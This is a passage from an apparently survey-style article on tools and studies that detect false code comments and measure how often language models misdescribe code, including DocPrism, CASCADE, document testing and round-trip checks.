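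DocPrism is a remedy for this. It gives the model a function, its documentation and a form with eight fields to fill in. The first two fields ask for short summaries of the documentation and the code. The other six are three yes-or-no questions, each with a space for details. For the Hoppscotch function that should return the highest index plus 1, a completed form might look like this in simplified wording:

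```text
Summary of the documentation:                 ...
Summary of the code:                          ...
Is something documented but not implemented?  No
Does the code correctly implement
  what the documentation mentions?            No
    Details: returns the index as is, without adding 1
Is some code not mentioned
  in the documentation?                       Yes
    Details: returns 0 if there are no items
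```

An ordinary program then deletes the answer to the last question, where the model can report omissions, and shows the user the rest with the conflicting passages highlighted. Xu and colleagues call the method "local categorization, external filtering". The categorization is local because the model only has to answer each question as it comes, not apply three definitions at once.

The DocPrism paper compares DocPrism with simpler versions on the 52 functions, all using LLaMA 3.1 70B, to find out which part of the design mattered. The recall given for DocPrism is the corrected value, 0.83.

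| Version | Functions flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 94% | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Prompt that forbids omissions | 98% | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Model labels each finding, program filters | 48% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| The same, with summaries first | 39% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| DocPrism | 14% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Moving the filter outside the model halved the number of flags, but the model often labelled an omission as a direct mismatch, so the filter let it through. Asking a separate question about each category mostly fixed this. In the headline result, the flag rate fell from 98% to 14% and F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.77. The two starting figures come from different prompts, but this makes little difference because the prompt with the 98% flag rate had an F1 of 0.21.

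Only six of the 52 functions were inconsistent, so the F1 score is less reliable than the drop in the flag rate. DocPrism flagged an average of 17% of the 1,991 functions, and between 17% and 24% when GPT-4.1 replaced LLaMA. Xu and colleagues did not check how many of GPT-4.1's flags were correct.

### Where DocPrism goes wrong

With LLaMA, DocPrism flagged 337 functions, of which 211 were confirmed cases, a precision of 0.63. Precision was highest for TypeScript (0.70) and Python (0.66), and lower for Java (0.58) and C++ (0.56). DocPrism often reported more than one problem per function. Of its 608 separate findings, 256 were wrong, and the researchers sorted these by cause.

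In 48% of the wrong findings, the model misread the code or the documentation. For instance, a comment in Tesseract notes that programmers should use the function together with another routine. The model took this remark as a feature that the function itself ought to implement, and reported it as missing. In another 35%, the model did not know what some other function does. This example, simplified here, comes from the Python library Requests:

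```python
# Print the bug information as formatted JSON.
def main(): print(json.dumps(info()))
```

The comment is correct, but the bug information comes from `info()`, whose code the model had not seen, so the model called the relation "unclear". Another 10% of the wrong findings were omissions that the filter had not removed. In the remaining 7%, the model understood both texts but failed to connect them. For example, one comment mentioned "expiring the current client". The code did this by setting the client to `undefined`, but the model did not count that as expiring it.

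The second cause matters less when checking a model's description of its own work, because an agent that has just edited a project can usually open `info()`, and so can a detector with access to the same files. Misreading is harder to fix from outside, because more context does not necessarily improve judgment.

### Opposite questions, conflicting answers

Kiecker and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question affects a model's answers. They asked GPT-4.1-mini whether a method and its documentation were consistent, and separately whether there was an inconsistency between them. A consistent model should give opposite answers. They asked each question once with only the method and its documentation, and once with the whole class containing the method. They set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers.

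The table shows how often the model reported a problem. The first column of results covers the 71 comments that developers later corrected, the second covers the corrected versions, and the third covers samples of 639 consistent methods, including those corrected versions.

| Question | Context | False comments flagged | Corrected versions flagged | Consistent methods flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
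| Consistent? | Method only | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| Inconsistent? | Method only | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Consistent? | Whole class | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Inconsistent? | Whole class | 29% | 19% | 25% |

All four set-ups are about equally bad at telling a false comment from its corrected version. Each flags the false comments only 9 to 12 percentage points more often than the corrected ones. The wording and the context change how often the model flags comments, but hardly affect how well it distinguishes the two versions. Adding the whole class reduced both false alarms and correct flags.

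Kiecker and colleagues read the model's explanations to see why the two questions gave different results. When asked about consistency, the model often commented on general style or missing error handling, whereas when asked about an inconsistency, it tended to look for a specific wrong word or line and so flagged less. This explanation fits the results on the corrected versions, but the pattern reverses on the wider set of consistent methods, where the question about inconsistency produces more false alarms. On that set, the model flagged ordinary methods almost as often as methods with a comment known to be false. Evidently, a prompt's effect on one set of functions doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

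The four set-ups also gave different verdicts on individual comments. At least one of them flagged 81% of the false comments, but all four flagged only 10%. For about seven in ten false comments, the verdict depended on how the researchers put the question. Requiring three of the four to agree helped a little, giving a precision of 0.61 on the balanced set, but it missed 63% of the false comments.

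Both studies appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much better at reading code and would probably avoid many of the misreadings that caused nearly half of DocPrism's wrong findings. It is less clear that they would report fewer omissions, because those reports are correct about the code and a stronger model can find more omissions. GPT-4.1 is newer than LLaMA 3.1, but it still flagged more than four functions in five with a similar prompt.

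Some comments are hard even for a careful person to judge by reading. The comment on `startsWithAny` falsely describes it as case-insensitive, but nothing in its body contradicts this because the comparison happens several calls deeper. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the comment contained an inconsistency, it usually answered no. When asked the opposite question, it once gave the right explanation, but only by guessing how the underlying method behaves, which a single call would have shown.

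## Detectors that run the code

According to its comment, `startsWithAny` ignores case, but calling it with `"HELLO world"` and `"hell"` shows that it doesn't. Detectors that run the code try to find such calls automatically. Most turn the comment into tests and check whether the code passes them. A test is a small program that calls a method with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one.

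A detector that runs the code can observe what it does instead of inferring it, however many other functions the code calls. But the expected result still depends on how the comment is interpreted, and a test based on a misreading will fail even when the comment is accurate. Much of the work on these detectors has gone into distinguishing false comments from bad tests.

### Translating tags into conditions

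The early tools kept to claims that leave little room for misreading. Tan, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *@tComment*, checked only claims about `null`, the value Java uses for "no object". If a negation such as "not" or "never" occurs within three words of "null" in a `@param` tag, the tool expects the method to throw an exception when that argument is null. If "null" occurs without a negation, it expects the method to run normally. A random test generator then calls the project's methods in long sequences, often with null arguments. This mismatch comes from the date library Joda-Time, in simplified form:

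```java
/** @param chrono  the chronology to use, not null */
void setPeriod(long duration, Chronology chrono)

period.setPeriod(0, null);   // expected: some exception; result: none
```

The developers accepted the report and changed the comment. They could have replied that "not null" only tells callers what to pass and doesn't specify what happens if they pass null. Tan and colleagues chose the stricter reading because a library's developers cannot rely on callers to follow the instruction.

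Across seven projects, the tool reported 68 possible inconsistencies, of which 29 were real, a precision of 0.43. Its reports of a missing exception were much more reliable (22 of 30 were real) than its reports of an unexpected one (4 of 34), because a random sequence of calls can cause an exception for many reasons, such as an earlier call storing a null value. The three-word rule also gave the wrong result for a parameter described as "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected", which allows null.

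Jdoctor covers more kinds of claim. *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it parses the English in a tag and matches nouns to variables and verbs to operations. For a parameter `fpp`, the phrase "must be positive and less than 1.0" becomes `fpp > 0 && fpp < 1.0`. On 829 comments that the researchers had translated by hand, Jdoctor had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.83. Those figures measure the translation, not how well the tool finds false comments.

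A correct translation of a comment can expose a contradiction between the comment and the code. According to the comment on `matchesNoneOf` in Google's Guava library, the method returned `true` if the matcher "matches every character in the sequence". Someone had probably copied this from a neighbouring method. Jdoctor translated the sentence faithfully, and the resulting condition failed when the code ran. Jdoctor could not translate some other comments. Checking "the sorted array" requires a loop, which Jdoctor could not write, and an exception "if there is trouble reading the file" does not correspond to any condition on the method's inputs.

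### Recording the behaviour first

METAMON generates tests from the code rather than the comment. It uses EvoSuite, a test generator that needs no language model, to call a method and record what it returns. For the altered method that returns `ine` instead of `line`, the test asserts that the result equals `ine`. A language model then reads the documentation and the test, but not the source code, and labels the assertion correct, incorrect or undecidable.

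Lee and colleagues ask the model about every assertion five times in each of two opposed forms, here "the result equals `ine`" and "the result does not equal `ine`". An answer that supports the recorded behaviour counts +1, an answer against it counts −1 and "undecidable" counts 0. Dividing the sum by ten gives a score between −1 and +1. Suppose the model rejects the first form four times, answers "undecidable" once, and accepts the second form all five times. The score is then (−4 − 5)/10 = −0.9, which is strong evidence that the code does not do what the documentation describes.

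Without the opposed wording, a negative score from GPT-3.5 was no better than a guess at which assertions were wrong. With both wordings, flagging every negative score gave a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48 on data in which half the assertions were wrong. Flagging only scores of −0.4 or lower raised precision to 0.93 and cut recall to 0.20. Most scores were exactly zero, either because the model gave no definite answer or because its answers cancelled out. Using both wordings suits a model whose verdict changes with the question, since contradictory answers produce no flag.

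Lee and colleagues examined the 21 wrong assertions that the model had approved with high confidence. The model reasoned badly in 16, in one case treating one half as smaller than one third. GPT-4 did considerably better on such cases. Three others required information about other code. The documentation was too vague in the remaining two, as with a method that converts "special characters" without saying which characters those are.

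EvoSuite chooses its inputs without reading the comment, so METAMON may never try an input for which the comment is false. METAMON also discards tests that expect an exception, because those have no simple opposite.

### Tests from the comment, without the body

Kang and colleagues derive test inputs from the comment, a technique they call document testing. A language model receives the comment and the method's signature, meaning its name and parameters. It also receives the name of the class, the constructors that create its objects and some example tests, because many of the tests the model writes would not compile without them. The model first lists the testable properties in the comment, in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", and then writes three tests for each.

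One of GPT-3's comments, for a method in the charting library JFreeChart, promised that the method returns null if it does not recognise the column key. The test for that property, slightly shortened, was:

```java
// WHEN the column key is not recognized, THEN the method returns null
assertNull(data.getValue("Row1", "UnknownCol"));   // result: UnknownKeyException
```

A developer can see from the failed test which sentence is wrong and which call disproves it. METAMON would have missed this error because the code throws an exception.

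The model that writes the tests does not see the method's body. If it did, it could notice the `UnknownKeyException` and write a test that expects it, which would pass and leave the false comment undetected. Kang and colleagues adopted this precaution on general grounds, and later experiments support it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests generated after faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests generated independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for ordinary bug-finding, replacing the code in the prompt with a docstring.

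Hiding the function body has a drawback, because the code often shows which inputs get special treatment. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a compromise to test whole applications. Their agent writes rules from the specification before it opens the code to look for inputs that might break them. They compared it with an agent that saw only the code. Of 169 distinct candidate bugs, both agents found 70, only the specification-first agent found 56, and only the code-only agent found 43. The same order would suit comment checking, where a detector could derive the expected results from the comment before reading the code to choose inputs.

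### How much a failed test should count

Some tests of an accurate comment will fail because the model wrote them badly, and many tests of an inaccurate comment will pass because most of what the comment says is true. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the passes and failures using a formula they derive from Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence.

Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. The method assumes only that p₁ is larger than p₂. It is easiest to work with odds, a probability divided by its complement, so that a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. A passing test multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, which is more than 1. A failing test multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is less than 1. After n_pass passes and n_fail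 failures:

```text
odds after = (p₁/p₂)^n_pass × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_fail × odds before
```

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

```text
log(odds after) = n_pass × log(p₁/p₂)
                + n_fail × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))
                + log(odds before)
```

The last term is the same for every comment, so it does not affect their ranking and can go. Dividing the rest by log(p₁/p₂), which is positive, leaves the score:

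```text
score = n_pass − w × n_fail,   where   w = − log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) / log(p₁/p₂)
```

Suppose tests pass 80% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and a failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The weight w is 0.693/0.288, so one failure offsets about 2.4 passes. Starting from even odds, eight passes and two failures (a score of 3.2) raise the probability that the comment is accurate to about 71%, while six passes and four failures (a score of −3.6) lower it to about 26%.

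Kang and colleagues print the fraction for w upside down. In this example, their version would give 0.42, so a failure would count less than half as much as a pass, even though it changes the odds much more. The misprint doesn't affect their results, because they tried a range of weights and never calculated w from the formula.

The weights that worked best were above 10. With weights that high, the score ranks comments almost entirely by their number of failures, and passes only break ties. High weights probably work best because Kang and colleagues label a comment inaccurate if even one phrase is false. The formula uses a single p₂ for every test of an inaccurate comment, but a comment with nine true claims and one false one will pass nearly all the tests of its true claims. The formula also treats the tests as independent, but three tests of the same misread property will tend to fail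 together.

### What document testing achieved

In the main experiment, GPT-3 wrote tests for 141 of its own comments, the ones that people could label without doubt. Accurate comments led to more passing tests. Kang and colleagues then set aside comments whose errors concerned intent or references to things that don't exist, since tests are a poor way to find those errors. On the rest, the area under the ROC curve was 0.67 at best. This is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

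That result is modest, but none of the nine other measures that Kang and colleagues tried on the GPT-3 comments had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Those measures included DocChecker, Deep-JIT and asking GPT-3 whether the comment and code agreed.

When used as a filter, document testing can remove 46% of the inaccurate comments (a recall of 0.46), but it also removes 28% of the correct ones (a specificity of 0.72).

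Some correct comments failed because the tests were faulty. One set of tests tried to read a file that did not exist, which left a required input null, so nearly every test failed. Another comment warned that a method was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it because a later version may remove it. The model wrongly assumed that calling a deprecated method has no effect, and tested for that.

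### CASCADE checks the tests with a second implementation

CASCADE, a tool by Kiecker and colleagues, deals with bad tests by also asking the model to write new code from the comment. If a test reflects the comment, the new code should pass it.

In the first phase, a model lists the behaviours described in the documentation and writes a test for each. CASCADE then runs the tests on the real code. If they do not compile, the model gets up to three attempts to repair them. CASCADE reports nothing if the repairs fail or if every test passes.

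If at least one test fails, the second phase begins. The model receives the class with the body of the method removed and writes a new body from the signature and the documentation. For `startsWithAny`, the new version should ignore case, as the comment promises. CASCADE then runs all the tests again, on the new code. Each test has one of four outcomes:

| Inputs and expected result | Real code | New code | How CASCADE treats it |
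|---|---|---|---|
| `"hello world"`, `"hell"`: true | Pass | Pass | Ignores it |
| `"HELLO world"`, `"hell"`: true | Fail | Pass | Evidence of an inconsistency |
| `"hello world"`, `"h"`, `"he"`, `"world"`: false | Fail | Fail | Ignores it; the test is probably wrong |
| `"Hello"`, `"a"`: false | Pass | Fail | Blocks any report; the new code is probably wrong |

The test with three search strings comes from a misreading, in which the text has to start with all of them rather than any one. Both versions of the code return `true`, so the test fails on both and doesn't count. The test in the last row fails only if the model wrote faulty code, such as a method that always returns `true`. CASCADE reports an inconsistency if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

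The rule against reversals can also suppress a correct report of a false comment. Kiecker and colleagues give the three-string example with a capital letter, as `"Hello world!"`, and say this test fails on both versions. But the real code is case-sensitive and finds no match, so the test would pass there and fail on the new code. CASCADE would then discard the whole method because of this one test, including the valid evidence from `"HELLO world"`.

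### CASCADE's scores

Kiecker and colleagues measured the effect of each step by testing on their balanced set of comments that developers had corrected, paired with the corrected versions. They used GPT-4.1-mini throughout.

| Condition for a report | False comments found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real code | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| A failed test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
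| The same, and no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The second implementation removes most of the false alarms but also more than half of the correct reports. On average, the model wrote about eight tests per method, of which two failed on both implementations and only 0.4 failed on the real code alone, so most failed tests were probably bad. Newer models still write bad tests. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, wrote test suites from specifications alone. A correct implementation written by people passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model.

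CASCADE distinguishes false comments from their corrected versions better than GPT-4.1-mini does by reading. It flagged 21% of the false comments and 3% of the corrected ones, a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 9 to 12 points for the four reading prompts. The two false alarms occurred because the tests and the new code made the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left open. The scores imply that CASCADE had also flagged the false versions of these two comments, and it may have done so because of the same wrong assumption rather than the actual error.

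When one in ten cases was inconsistent, CASCADE's precision fell to 0.39, although its specificity was still 0.96. The best of the other methods reached a precision of 0.20.

The team also ran earlier versions of the tool, mostly with the weaker model GPT-4o-mini, on current Java, C# and Rust projects. They reported 13 new inconsistencies, one of them in `startsWithAny`, and maintainers have since fixed 10. In the nine projects with these inconsistencies, CASCADE flagged 74 of about 7,750 methods. The team confirmed 30 of the flags and considered 17 of those too minor to report.

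In some of the 13 cases, the comment was right and the code was wrong. For example, a method in the C# library Bogus should return a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, but it crashed when the minimum was close to the largest possible value. In another case, the comment was incomplete. A function in the Rust library RustQuant sets a value and returns the difference between the new value and the old one, but its comment did not mention this. The model wrote tests that checked for the new value, so they failed. By the definitions used here, that comment under-promises but is not false. Test-based detectors can therefore also report omissions, when the model's tests rely on a guess about something the comment leaves out.

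### How far newer models change the picture

CASCADE's low recall is partly due to weak tests. For most of the false comments it missed, the tests did not compile or did not include the input that would have exposed the error. Results from property-based testing suggest that current models are much better at writing tests that compile and at covering such inputs. In property-based testing, the author states a rule that should hold for all inputs and writes a generator that produces hundreds of random ones. For `startsWithAny`, a rule might be that converting the text to uppercase never changes the result.

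*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, choosing faults that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. Agents had to find them using the documentation as the only statement of correct behaviour. A fault counted as found if a test failed with the fault present and passed with it removed. When agents were told to use property-based testing, recall ranged from 42.1% to 83.4% across models. Shukla and colleagues later reached 88% with Claude Opus 5.

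These numbers are not directly comparable with CASCADE's 21%, because the agents knew that a fault existed and the researchers had selected faults that tests can expose. The benchmark also does not measure false alarms on sound code. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) is the better guide to those. In that study, an agent tested properties that Python packages claim to have, and according to Jing and colleagues, 56% of its reports were valid when people checked them.

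### Claims that tests miss

All of these tools need code that runs, which rules out unfinished programs and many that depend on a paid service or special hardware.

These detectors can also miss comments that refer to code that doesn't exist, because their tests must compile. A test that follows the comment and calls the non-existent `addOption` will not compile. Document testing ignores such tests, and CASCADE treats a method as sound if its tests still do not compile after three repairs.

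Tests are also little help in checking comments about intent, such as the one on the supported compression methods. Claims about speed are hard to test because a test that checks results will pass however long a search takes, and timings depend on the machine and the input. Comments about a single line inside a function are also hard to check, because a test calls the whole function.

Vague comments cause both missed faults and false alarms. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) explains that when a description leaves an unusual case open, the test writer has to guess what the code should do. A writer who overlooks the case misses a real fault, and one who guesses wrong writes a test that correct code fails. For example, "Returns the matching items" does not specify what happens when nothing matches. An empty list, null and an exception would all be compatible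 with it, so a test that accepts only one of them checks for behavior the comment does not specify.

### When one model writes the comment and the tests

A model that tests its own comments may repeat its own mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes the general problem. If a model misreads a request and then writes both code and tests from that misreading, the tests pass even though both are wrong. A second agent may not help much if it runs on the same model, because it shares the first agent's training data and habits.

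That failure matters less for measuring self-description, since a comment can be accurate even when the code is not what the user wanted. The measurement suffers when a model makes the same assumptions in writing the comment and in testing the code against it. A model used to Python, where ranges exclude their endpoint, may write "returns the items from start to end" above code that leaves out the last item, without noticing the ambiguity, and later write a test that expects that item to be missing. The test passes, although many readers would take the comment to mean that the item is included. A model that overlooked negative numbers when it wrote a comment may also fail to test them.

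The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied models that use release notes to repair code after a library changes. Models that misread a note tended to write tests that agreed with the misreading. On such tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B's own tests let through 13% of its wrong repairs, compared with 3% for a separate test writer. But across model families, a model's tests let through 16% of its own wrong repairs and 19% of those by other models, so there was no sign that models were especially bad at catching their own errors. The test writer's skill seemed to matter more than whether it had also written the repair.

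The results for document testing support the same conclusion. GPT-3's tests separated accurate from inaccurate comments slightly better when GPT-3 had written the comments (area under the curve 0.67) than when the open model StarCoder had (0.63). The two sets of comments also differ in other ways, and both describe code that people wrote. A model that also wrote the code would have one more chance to carry the same assumption into its tests, and neither experiment measured that effect.

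## How often models misdescribe code

Measuring how often models write false comments requires checking a sample by hand. Kang and colleagues did this in 2024 and found hardly any earlier studies that had. Most researchers had scored generated comments with measures such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a comment shares with one a programmer wrote. Replacing "negative" with "positive" can make a comment false but barely lowers its score on such a measure.

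Few counts of false statements exist even now. They cover older models, and those models were describing code that somebody else had written.

### 540 comments checked by hand

Kang and colleagues drew their 180 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They took public methods from files that developers had edited to fix a bug, and chose those with the longest comments, partly to have a detailed reference for checking. The sample therefore leans towards complicated methods, and a model would probably make fewer errors on the short, simple functions that make up much of most programs.

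The open model StarCoder, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each wrote a comment for every method. One researcher compared each generated comment with the original comment, the method's code and the code of the methods it calls. A second researcher independently labelled some of the comments and discussed them with the first. The first researcher's labels matched the agreed labels in 87% of cases, but this figure probably overstates their reliability because the first researcher helped decide the agreed labels.

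At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's. With 180 comments per model, sampling error alone gives GPT-4's rate a range of about 15% to 26%.

The two most common of the four error types are misreading code the model can see and guessing wrongly about methods that the code calls. Tests can often expose both. An agent that can open other files should guess wrongly less often. But Kang and colleagues doubt that more context would solve the problem, because GPT-3 also misread code it had been given.

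### Nine techniques that found no pattern

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the scores from each of nine existing techniques differed between accurate and inaccurate comments, using the 141 GPT-3 comments with clear labels. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the scores were unrelated to accuracy.

| Technique | What it does | p-value |
|---|---|---|
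| GPT-3, reasoning step by step | Judges whether comment and code agree | 0.17 |
| SentenceBERT | Compares the comment with the programmer's | 0.18 |
| Deep-JIT | Classifies the comment-code pair | 0.21 |
| GPT-3, asked directly | Judges whether comment and code agree | 0.25 |
| CodeBERT | Measures how close comment and code are | 0.25 |
| BLEU | Compares the comment with the programmer's | 0.39 |
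| CodeT5 | Measures how close comment and code are | 0.67 |
| DocChecker | Classifies the comment-code pair | 0.74 |
| CID | Looks for wrong chatbot answers about software | 0.75 |

None of these comes near the usual threshold of 0.05, and a second statistical test gave almost the same values.

The small sample is part of the explanation. If a third of the 141 comments were inaccurate, the test compared about 47 inaccurate comments with 94 accurate ones. With a sample that size, a detector's measured area under the ROC curve must be about 0.60 to reach significance, so a detector whose true area is 0.60 will miss significance about half the time. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that any of the nine detectors is strong, but it can't rule out a weak one.

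Document testing reached an area under the curve of only 0.67, yet its reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹, suggests a much bigger advantage. A p-value that small is hard to get from so few comments, so the calculation probably counted five repeated runs on the same comments as separate evidence.

The kind of error also affects detection. Five of the nine techniques (the four similarity measures and CID) were not designed to find false comments. A long comment with one wrong condition is still very similar to a correct one. Deep-JIT and DocChecker were designed for the task, but they were trained on outdated comments on single tags and summaries, whereas GPT-3 wrote whole comments for the current code.

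This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because DocChecker also did badly on the human-written comments in the CASCADE trial. The main cause is probably that the tools were weak. GPT-3's failure to judge its own comments is weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same question, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Tracing names from the summary to the code

In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) had seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, write detailed summaries of Java methods. Experienced Java programmers checked 411 of the summaries, often spending half an hour or more on each, and found a false description in 130 of them (32%).

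The programmers judged whether each summary correctly described every class, variable or function it mentioned. They found that 303 of the 9,933 descriptions (3%) were wrong. The percentage of false summaries comes from the same data, but a summary counted as false if even one of its descriptions was wrong, and the average summary contained about 24. A model that writes longer comments can therefore have a larger share of them counted as false, even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

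One of the errors concerned this method, reconstructed here from its description:

```java
int getJobID(String jobName) { return -1; }
```

One method ignores its input and always returns −1, but IBM's model Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's ID. The model evidently inferred this over-promise from the method's name. Maharaj and colleagues attribute 13% of the errors to misleading names like this one and 52% to complex code, such as conditions with many parts.

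Their detector, also called ETF, uses a parser to list the names in the code. A language model lists the names in the summary, and an ordinary program matches the two lists. Any name in the summary without a match in the code counts as an error. For each matched name, ETF collects the sentences that mention it, and a language model judges whether they describe it correctly. A single wrong description flags the summary.

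The matching step can catch invented references that tests miss, such as `addOption`. It also causes false alarms when a summary mentions something real that is not in the code provided. ETF can fail to check a description if the summary changes the form of a name, for example by writing "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`.

With GPT-4o as the judge, ETF had an F1 score of 0.73. GPT-4o scored 0.28 when it had to find the wrong descriptions in a whole summary at once. These scores average the F1 for false summaries and the F1 for sound ones, so tossing a coin would give about 0.48. To score as low as 0.28, GPT-4o must have flagged nearly every summary, much as LLaMA and GPT-4.1 did with simple prompts in the DocPrism study. A score of 0.73 is consistent with finding about 70% of the false summaries and flagging roughly a quarter of the sound ones.

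### The missing rate for current models

There appears to be no comparable count for models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest figures come from *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which scores models' answers to 15 questions about code. On average, the models gave false information on 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 did so least often, on 6 of the 15, while OpenAI's o3, one of the best models overall, did so on 10.

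Three other models gave false information in only 7 answers each, but scored lower overall because they left more out. Counting false statements therefore favors models that write less. The rates are also imprecise, since 10 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from 42% to 85%. Answering questions that need an expert is probably harder than writing a comment.

Recent studies of documentation are larger but don't measure how often the descriptions are false. *Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) evaluated docstrings that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 wrote for 6,932 Python methods. It measured how similar these were to the programmers' own docstrings. A Claude model also ranked two generated docstrings and the original from best to worst, but the highest-ranked docstring may still contain a false statement.

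In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had four models rate documentation written by eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. Average faithfulness ratings ranged from 2.50 for Llama 4 Scout to 4.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these ratings cannot be converted into a share of false statements. It is also unclear whether a high "hallucination" rating means more hallucination or less. A high rating lowers the total score in the paper's formula, yet Ghrab and colleagues credit the Gemini models with low hallucination even though those models have the highest ratings.

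Current models read code much better than GPT-4 did in 2024, so they would probably make false statements in fewer than a fifth of their comments on the same methods, though how many fewer is unknown.

### Describing what the code should do

A model can understand code and still describe it falsely if it describes what the programmer presumably meant. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* examined this in 318 Java methods with known bugs. The aim was to write better tests by replacing the faulty code in the prompt with a docstring, so the models were told to look for mistakes and then describe a correct version of the method. Two people read all 636 docstrings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus.

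| What the docstring described | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy behaviour | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
| The corrected behaviour | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| Neither | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

For writing tests, a docstring that preserves the bug is a failure. As a description of the code, it is accurate, and the docstrings with the corrected behaviour are the false ones. One method, for example, builds a piece of a web page:

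```java
return " title=\"" + toolTipText + "\" alt=\"\"";
```

The bug is that the method inserts the tooltip text without escaping it (replacing characters that a browser would treat as markup). According to the docstring, the method "ensures the tooltip text is properly escaped". A programmer who believed this might pass in text from a stranger and create a security hole. The title is also supposed to be empty if the text is null, according to the docstring, but the code would produce the title "null".

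The 62% and 47% figures show how readily a model can write a convincing description of code that doesn't exist, but they aren't rates of accidental misdescription, because the models were following instructions. A milder prompt asked for the method's "functionality and intention" and mentioned only that the code might be buggy. Nobody checked those docstrings by hand, but they led to more bug-finding tests than the code itself did, which suggests that some of them also described the corrected behaviour.

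The same data roughly indicate how well tests can expose such docstrings. Tests written from Gemini's 198 corrected descriptions revealed the bug in 80 methods (40%), and tests written from Qwen's 151 revealed it in 55 (36%). In the remaining cases, a reader would have had a false docstring and no test to expose the bug.

A model that describes its own code also has access to its plan for that code. If the code contains a bug that the model hasn't detected, a docstring based on the plan will be false in exactly the cases where the bug matters.

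### Rebuilding the code from its description

Another way to check a description is to have a model write code from it and compare the result with the original code. This check, called a round trip, needs no human labels, but it tests whether the description is complete as well as whether it is true.

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) uses round trips to improve docstrings. Its tool, Documentary, hides the body of a Python function and has a model write it again from the docstring and the rest of the file. The same model then judges whether the new body is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the model lists the differences, revises the docstring and tries again, up to five times by default.

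The team evaluated Documentary on 238 functions from 12 projects, using the projects' own tests to check whether the new code behaved like the old. Docstrings that GPT-4.1 nano wrote in a single step were sufficient for 34.0% of the functions, and Documentary raised this to 53.4%. Of the pairs of function bodies that the model classified as equivalent, 66.4% also behaved the same in the tests.

It would be wrong to conclude that 66% of the single-step docstrings were false. Many probably just left out a detail that the code depends on. A docstring can also pass with a false statement in it, if the statement doesn't affect the new code. Eghbali and colleagues give an example from the coding agent OpenHands, abridged here, in which a server reads a list of the websites that may send it requests:

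```python
if allow_origins_str: allow_origins = tuple(...)
else:                 allow_origins = ()
```

According to the docstring, the list of permitted sites "defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". An empty list normally permits no sites, so "allowing all origins" is wrong. A model can still write the correct code from this docstring, because the docstring also mentions the empty tuple.

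Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, measured how much a model's description of code helps it write that code again. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with solutions written by people. Each model described a solution in at most 128 characters, then tried to rewrite the solution once with the description and once without it. The "lift" is the success rate with the description minus the rate without it. The last column of this table is the round-trip rate minus the lift, which is the success rate without the description.

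| Model | Solved from the original problem | Rebuilt from own description | Rebuilt with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% |

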